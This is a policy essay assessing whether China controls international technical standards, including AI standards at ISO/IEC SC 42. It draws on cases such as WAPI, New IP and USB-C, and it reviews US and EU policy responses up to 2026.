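Patrick Lozada argued in the DigiChina forum that "no single party can determine the trajectory of a particular standard" because standards bodies work by consensus, under rules and with a good deal of public visibility. China has tested this at least twice with proposals that the state or a leading company cared about.

In 2006 China asked ISO to adopt WAPI, its national standard for wireless network security. WAPI was meant to fix weaknesses its supporters saw in Wi-Fi, but it would also have made it easier for a state to monitor and control wireless networks. Seaman reports that an ISO technical review found that the two standards competed, and that ISO could not adopt WAPI because it had already adopted Wi-Fi. State backing and a huge home market were not enough to get WAPI adopted internationally, though China kept it as its national standard.

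The WAPI case is now twenty years old, and China's technology was much weaker then. WAPI also lost partly because it came late. Seaman thinks China learned from this to make its proposals early, before a field has any standard, as it then did with the internet of things. WAPI's defeat is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a new field.

A better test is New IP, a core protocol for the internet that Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed at the ITU more than a decade later. Lozada thinks most Chinese standards work is harmless, but made an exception for this proposal because it would push the internet's design towards state control. It would also have moved work on the internet's protocols from the IETF, where engineers decide, to a body made up of governments. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* describes the prevailing interpretation that Beijing wants to replace the liberal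 values built into the internet with alternatives that suit authoritarian governments.

The ITU did not adopt New IP, even though the ITU was where China had the most posts and proposals, and a Chinese official was running it at the time. If posts and proposals gave China control over what is adopted, New IP should have passed.

In *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, Pollock and Taylor say they believe that China is seeking dominance over emerging technologies by taking leadership posts in many organisations, and that its skilful use of procedure at first "caught democratic countries napping". On this view, the defence worked only because governments and companies eventually noticed what China was doing. A less conspicuous proposal might be adopted because nobody with a reason to object is paying attention.

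Lozada's argument has a weakness, because consensus stops a proposal only when someone turns up to oppose it. Exovera found that China's lead at the ITU came partly from openings that others did not compete for. Lozada seems to accept this, since his own remedy is "robust participation".

Baron and Kanevskaia are also less confident than Lozada in the rules. They think bodies in which each country has an equal vote are especially open to lobbying. The chairs who judge whether a group has reached consensus often work for companies with a stake in the result. Participants have accused Western chairs, too, of favouring their employers, although the IETF's appeal bodies found no conflict of interest in the cases that Baron and Kanevskaia examined. So consensus makes it hard for one country to force a contested standard through, but it does not guarantee a fair process.

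### What the newer counts add

The most thorough recent count is by Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Barrett built a new dataset on ISO and the IEC from more than two decades of annual reports and other institutional data. China is now the most active participant across the two bodies combined. It has also increased its leadership positions in their technical committees fivefold to 17-fold, depending on the measure, and has overtaken major Western powers. Participation by some Western countries, including the United States, has levelled off or declined.

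Barrett's multiples sound very different from China's sixth place in 2021 partly because Barrett covers several kinds of post at both bodies, while Sheehan and Feldgoise's ranking covers only ISO secretariats. The multiples are also large because China started with so few posts. A country that goes from 2 posts to 34 has seventeen times as many but may still have fewer than Germany.

Barrett found that any capture or distortion of the two bodies was "yet to become apparent", though he thought it could still happen. When he compared each country's role with measures of its innovation, China's rise mostly matched the growth of its economy and technology. The countries with more influence than their innovation would predict were the richer OECD members, above all the European ones.

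The 2025 Clingendael report, *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics*, is more pessimistic. It traces a path from control at home to regional dominance and then global influence, and treats China's rise as the basis for long-term dominance. Clingendael's case study of mobile networks, *Standardisation in practice*, re-examines TD-SCDMA, the Chinese 3G standard that never caught on abroad. The ITU approved it as a candidate standard in 2000 and 3GPP accepted it in 2001, so committee approval does not guarantee market success. Working on TD-SCDMA did, however, teach Chinese companies how standardisation works at home and abroad. This fits Baron and Kanevskaia's findings about experience, and means that developing a standard can be worthwhile even if the standard fails.

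In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Futurewei, an American company with close ties to Huawei. The committee alleged that Futurewei had placed people linked to Huawei in leadership roles at the ITU and at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, to promote proposals that would reshape the internet. Futurewei takes part in the ITU as an American member, so all the counts by country miss any influence Huawei has through it or companies like it. But the allegation concerns posts and proposals rather than adopted standards, and the most famous proposal to reshape the internet failed.

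Sceptics once described China as a newcomer with modest numbers, clearly underrepresented among the chairs at 3GPP, and the newer figures show that this is no longer true. But those figures measure participation, so they do not refute the claim that China lacks control. Barrett, who has the highest counts, agrees that there is no capture so far.

A proper test of Chinese control would follow China's proposals from submission to publication and record who objected, what changed and how each member voted. Exovera found that Chinese progress in shaping ISO standards was comparatively untracked, and Barrett wants the standards bodies to publish more about votes, proposals and contributions. Without these records, the case against Chinese control depends on a few well-known defeats and on the small number of people who have reported abuses. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that China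 already dictates standards, but it could easily miss influence over texts that nobody else cared enough to contest.

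## When others must follow a standard, and what governments should do

Even a standard that Chinese engineers wrote and ISO adopted gives China little power if everyone else can leave it alone. Helen Toner thought that they usually can, and that people believe otherwise because they generalise from 5G. In the 2021 DigiChina forum, Toner named four features that made 5G unusual:

- Phones and networks have to work together across borders. The standards are voluntary in theory, but in practice a country or company can hardly opt out.
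- 5G followed several earlier generations of mobile technology, so everyone knew which bodies would write the standards and how.
- The standards had to come as one coherent package, because 5G would not function if companies adopted only parts of it.
- Chinese companies came to the discussions with a clear technical lead, which Toner thought was perhaps the most important feature.

Toner contrasted this with phone chargers. Consumers prefer a single plug but can live with two, so Apple kept its own Lightning connector on the iPhone while most other makers switched to USB-C.

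She expected AI to have more in common with chargers than with 5G. Nobody knew whose AI standards would catch on, or whether any would, so companies could ignore a process that produced nothing useful. AI also covers so many technologies that different bodies would standardise pieces of it as the need arose, and China would gain little by interfering with any one of them. Chinese companies were also rarely as far ahead as they had been in 5G.

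Toner accepted that there might be other cases like 5G. The obvious candidate is 6G, which shares the first three features. Only the fourth, the technical lead, is still uncertain.

### How AI compares in late 2026

SC 42 is the nearest thing AI has to a settled venue, and China does not run it. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the secretariat and Wael Diab as the chair until the end of 2027. But this arrangement was a compromise. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reported a fierce contest for the secretariat. As a consolation to China, Beijing hosted the first meeting and Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, became chair.

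Jeffrey Ding later gave a reason in ChinaFile not to overstate the importance of such appointments. He noted that Huawei's leadership posts in working groups tended to go to Westerners, although almost everyone else it sent was Chinese. Engineers who have spent years earning their peers' respect may not want to lose it by doing favours for an employer.

Chinese experts do a fair amount of SC 42's drafting. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), more than 100 of them take part, and they lead the working groups on data and on computational methods. They had led six published documents by December 2025 and were leading work on five more.

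Only two of the six Chinese-led documents are full international standards, one on data quality and one on knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, which are more provisional, and two are technical reports, which contain information but no requirements. ISO credits SC 42 with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals, so the Chinese-led documents make up roughly a tenth of its output at most. One of the five still in progress, a guide to the risks of generative AI, could matter more.

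In 2018 Ding and colleagues worried that SC 42's broad remit, combined with China's strong start, could let Chinese participants shape ethical and social norms as well as technical ones. Beijing wants a larger role. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) describes the plans of China's national AI standards committee, which mirrors the international SC 42 and has the same number. The committee wants to turn Chinese standards into international ones, submit more proposals, take the lead on governance and trustworthiness, and get other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks. It also plans to adopt more international standards at home, though by July 2025 its international working group had adopted only two key standards from the international SC 42.

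In 2024 the Chinese government set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. SESEC's figures end in December 2025, so they don't show whether China met it. But the target only counts participation, and a country with more than 100 experts in SC 42's groups is unlikely to miss it. Leadership is a better measure of influence, and China had led 11 standards, including unfinished ones.

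AI standards have not come as a single package either. By December 2025, China's plans listed 344 AI standards, up from 280 in July, on subjects ranging from chips to the grading of smart earphones. The ITU, the IETF, the IEEE and the European standards bodies also work on AI standards alongside SC 42, and the Chinese committee follows or wants closer ties with all of them.

Toner's argument is weakest for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A hospital can use one company's model regardless of what other hospitals use, but agents from different companies need a common protocol to find each other and work together. China is drafting nine guidance documents on agents, seven of them about how agents connect, including how they identify themselves and use outside tools. Experts told the December meeting that the documents could later become voluntary or even mandatory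 national standards.

So interoperability may become essential for this part of AI, but that would not give China control, because others are working on the same problem. American companies, not a formal standards body, developed two widely known protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. If China made its own protocol compulsory at home, the more likely result would be two incompatible systems, which is closer to Seaman's worry than to Chinese control.

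The best Chinese models in late 2026 are some months behind the leading American ones, although they are the strongest whose weights anyone can download. In *Strategic technology competition revisited*, a journal article accepted in November 2025, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin found that China produced more AI papers and patents than any other country but was weaker in basic research. They also found that its AI standards were mostly about applications such as face recognition and self-driving cars. They thought the weakness in basic research limited Chinese companies' ability to set standards through the market, except in particular applications.

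They also saw that free, open models could get around it by spreading Chinese technology to developing countries and start-ups that do not want to pay for American products. Developers who build on a model tend to adopt the tools and formats that come with it, which no committee has to approve. Toner's four conditions are a good test of whether China could control AI through a standards body, but they are little help in judging this route.

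In April 2026, more than 30 Chinese standards specialists met in Beijing because Chinese AI companies were struggling abroad. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that the companies' products did not fully align with international standards and that the companies adapted poorly to foreign rules. People who want a bigger standards programme have a reason to stress these problems, but the problems are hard to reconcile with the idea that China writes the rules.

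China is doing better in some neighbouring fields. A Chinese expert chairs the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, which is under the same parent committee as SC 42, and China got involved early, as Seaman expected. But SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* mentions that Japan, the United States and Britain questioned what the subcommittee should cover, and that a new group will clarify its scope.

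### Whether a bad standard can be ignored

Toner's own example is now out of date. In 2022 the European Union passed a law that requires new phones sold there to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024. The law refers directly to the technical standard for USB-C, which an industry group wrote and the IEC then adopted. It required Apple to follow a previously voluntary standard that the company had ignored for years, and Apple dropped Lightning from its new iPhones worldwide in September 2023.

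The USB-C case weakens the claim that companies can always opt out of a standard, but it doesn't show that China can force them to adopt one. The European Union made USB-C mandatory, and American companies had done much of the work on it. Companies' ability to opt out depends on whether the government of a large market writes the standard into its law.

EU law can also press companies to follow a standard that is formally voluntary. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. If a system meets a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in some other way, but this is likely to cost more and leave it less certain of the result.

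A Chinese-led text could in principle get this status, because the European bodies often adopt ISO and IEC standards as their own, as they did in 2024 with SC 42's standard on AI risk management. But even if a Chinese delegate got an unwelcome clause through SC 42, European national bodies would still have to approve the text, and the European Commission would have to accept it, before the presumption applied.

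World trade law also puts some pressure on governments to follow international standards, such as those ISO publishes, but leaves them a good deal of room to refuse. When a government regulates a product, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires it to base the rules on relevant international standards, if they exist. This requirement is the source of what Rühlig calls legal power. But a government can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security or health. The agreement also covers only goods, and companies sell much of their AI as an online service.

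China can use its own market as the EU does, and it has tried. In 2003 it planned to require WAPI, its wireless security standard, in every wireless device sold in the country. According to Zhu and colleagues, the United States and others attacked the plan as a trade barrier, and the dispute nearly went to the WTO. China backed down, and Wi-Fi is now the norm there too, although government departments still have to use WAPI.

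More recent pressure has been less direct. In October 2025 China published a voluntary standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risks, and one of its institutes then announced pilot assessments in industries including finance and defence. SESEC warned European companies that Chinese customers might soon expect them to pass such an assessment, because voluntary standards in China have often become conditions for doing business. This is a burden on foreign companies in China, but it doesn't affect those that sell nothing there.

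Chinese experts do not feel bound by what they write for SC 42. When the national committee discussed a Chinese standard on generative AI risks in December 2025, the main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, had also contributed to the Chinese-led international guide on the same subject. They planned to borrow the guide's framework but change the technical content so much that the Chinese standard would not count as an adoption. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the Chinese standard before the international guide. If China can depart from an international standard that its own experts lead, other countries can too.

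### How alarm has affected policy

Toner wrote in ChinaFile that the main challenge for countries responding to China was "to not overreact". The events after Huawei's blacklisting in May 2019 show the harm an overreaction might do.

American export law can treat a technical conversation or an email as an export, so organisations that had Huawei as a member feared breaking the law. The Wi-Fi Alliance restricted Huawei's participation, and the SD Association, which sets the standard for memory cards, removed it from its list of members. Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) reports that both had reversed these decisions by 29 May, within about a week, and that Huawei was also back in JEDEC, the body for microelectronics standards. A Huawei representative said the SD Association had never fully cancelled Huawei's membership, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI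 was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019).

The IEEE took slightly longer, replacing its guidance of 22 May eleven days later with a statement that employees of blacklisted companies could serve as editors and peer reviewers. But IEEE (2019) still told members to ask a lawyer about private conversations with these employees. That advice is hard to follow during a coffee break, when engineers settle many technical disagreements.

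The exclusions ended quickly, but it took the US government five years to deal with the effect on American companies.

| Date | What the Commerce Department did | What remained unclear or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Issued a temporary licence for work on 5G standards alongside Huawei | Work on other standards |
| June 2020 | Let companies share some low-level technology with Huawei in standards bodies | Other blacklisted companies |
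| September 2022 | Extended this to many other blacklisted companies and to some encryption | More than 400 organisations blacklisted under other provisions |
| July 2024 | Removed such sharing from export control if the standard is, or is meant to be, published | Work on standards that nobody intends to publish |

The 2022 step responded to companies that, according to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, were staying away "out of an abundance of caution". Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) summarises the last step, a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). In the rule, the department admitted that American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies, and added that some bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. It concluded that the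 national security danger of losing American participation "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology.

The department relied heavily on comments from industry, which already wanted looser controls. Still, the admission is fairly convincing, because government agencies do not often conclude that one of their own security measures has harmed security.

It is less clear that alarm about standards was to blame. Washington blacklisted Huawei because of wider security concerns, and the damage to standards work seems to have been accidental. Some proposals in Congress are better examples of harm that such alarm could cause. Patrick Lozada told ChinaFile in 2022 that the government was considering barring NIST from certain forums that Chinese organisations could also join. Other proposals would have required standards bodies to prove their commitment to democratic values. At a House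 hearing that year, reported by the American Institute of Physics, the standards lawyer Andrew Updegrove called such laws an "existential threat" to global standards and asked why China or Russia couldn't impose their own conditions if the United States could.

Exclusion might also push China towards the methods that worry Rühlig most. Zhu and colleagues read 38 Chinese policy documents on AI standards and found that 19 aimed to take Chinese standards abroad, with the Belt and Road the tool mentioned most often. They argue that China turned increasingly to developing countries as Western markets and standards bodies became harder for it to influence. Foreign engineers can at least object to a Chinese proposal in ISO, but not to standards set through a railway loan agreement.

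### What the authors would do about it

The table draws on articles from DigiChina and ChinaFile. The articles differ on how worrying China's influence is, but most make similar recommendations.

| Author | View of China's role | What governments should do | What they should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | More mundane than talk of dominance suggests | Subsidise participation, lift export barriers, watch for rare cases like 5G | Interfering in most standards work |
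| Lozada | A net benefit, despite its flaws | Expand grants to companies and standards bodies | Taking over from industry or excluding China |
| Webster | Depends on the standard | Provide expertise and help participants who lack money | Copying China's system |
| Rühlig | A cause for concern | Offer tax breaks and training, coordinate with allies | Giving up privately led standard-setting or cooperating blindly |
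| Russel and Berger | A source of alarm | Give smaller companies grants and tax breaks, bring officials and delegates together every year | Telling companies what to do or abandoning diplomacy |

The assessments can disagree about China's influence and still agree that more engineers from other countries should take part in the standards bodies. Their participation would make it harder for China to dominate those bodies if it is close to doing so, and would improve the standards even if it isn't. The American associations that commented on NIST's study also wanted more participation, and most asked for subsidies, though they had a financial interest because they would have received the money.

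These papers contain little about how to avoid the problem China's own subsidies have created. A government that pays for each proposal will get a lot of them, so it seems safer to pay for travel and engineers' time, regardless of how many proposals they submit.

The assessments differ mainly on how far governments should coordinate standards work. Toner would mostly leave it to industry, with governments stepping in only where a standard could do serious harm. Rühlig welcomed the EU's 2022 plan for a high-level forum in which officials and standards experts would set priorities together. Lozada saw the same forum as a step towards a state-led system. Seaman thought that Europe's model, with its limited political oversight, might suit competition with China better than America's hands-off approach.

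Ding raised safety as a benefit of standards, which the others mostly did not discuss. Standards in dangerous industries such as nuclear power require records that help investigators trace what went wrong, and similar standards could help prevent accidents with new technologies. They would work better if Chinese companies followed them too, which is a reason to include China in setting them.

### Policy since 2023

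The United States published its first national standards strategy for emerging technologies in May 2023, promising more investment and participation while leaving industry in charge. China and the United States now each tend to see the other as more centrally directed than itself. Analysts at a Chinese government think tank nevertheless called the new American approach a "high-intensity government intervention model", according to Zhu and colleagues.

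The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more openly competitive. Its aim, quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), is to sell the whole range of American AI technology, from hardware to standards, to any country that will join "America's AI alliance". The plan also calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Exporting standards together with the technology that uses them is close to what Rühlig criticised in China's package deals, although the plan does not propose making loans conditional on adopting the standards.

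China published its own plan a few days later. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), it favours work through the ITU, ISO and IEC and promises help for developing countries. The plan sounds friendlier than the American one, but it is no more reliable as evidence of what its government will do.

Congress has come closer to this advice. In July 2026 a House committee approved the Utilize Standards for All Act, or USA Act, and sent it to the full House. According to *USA Act Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in International Standards*, from the American mechanical engineers' society ASME, the bill addresses the cost of travel and long-running meetings, which keeps out smaller companies and universities. The bill as introduced calls for an analysis of where holding meetings in the United States would help Americans take part. Amendments listed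 by the House Science Committee would have NIST consider access to standards meetings when it awards grants.

The European Union has restricted foreign influence more directly. In 2022 Rühlig supported a proposal to protect European standards linked to EU law from non-European companies. The resulting regulation has applied since July 2023. When the Commission requests a standard, only delegates of national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the finished text. The rule mainly affects ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies from anywhere in the world can be members and vote. The rule limits American companies as much as Chinese ones, and both can still send engineers to help draft the standards.

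For AI the rule changes little, because national bodies already made these decisions at CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations that share responsibility for the AI Act's standards. Their joint AI committee has kept talking to China. In July 2026 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai and met members of China's national AI standards committee. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports that they discussed where the two sides' approaches complement each other and whether they could cooperate on testing and governance. They could start from the SC 42 document that China's new risk standard and the European committee's work both draw on.
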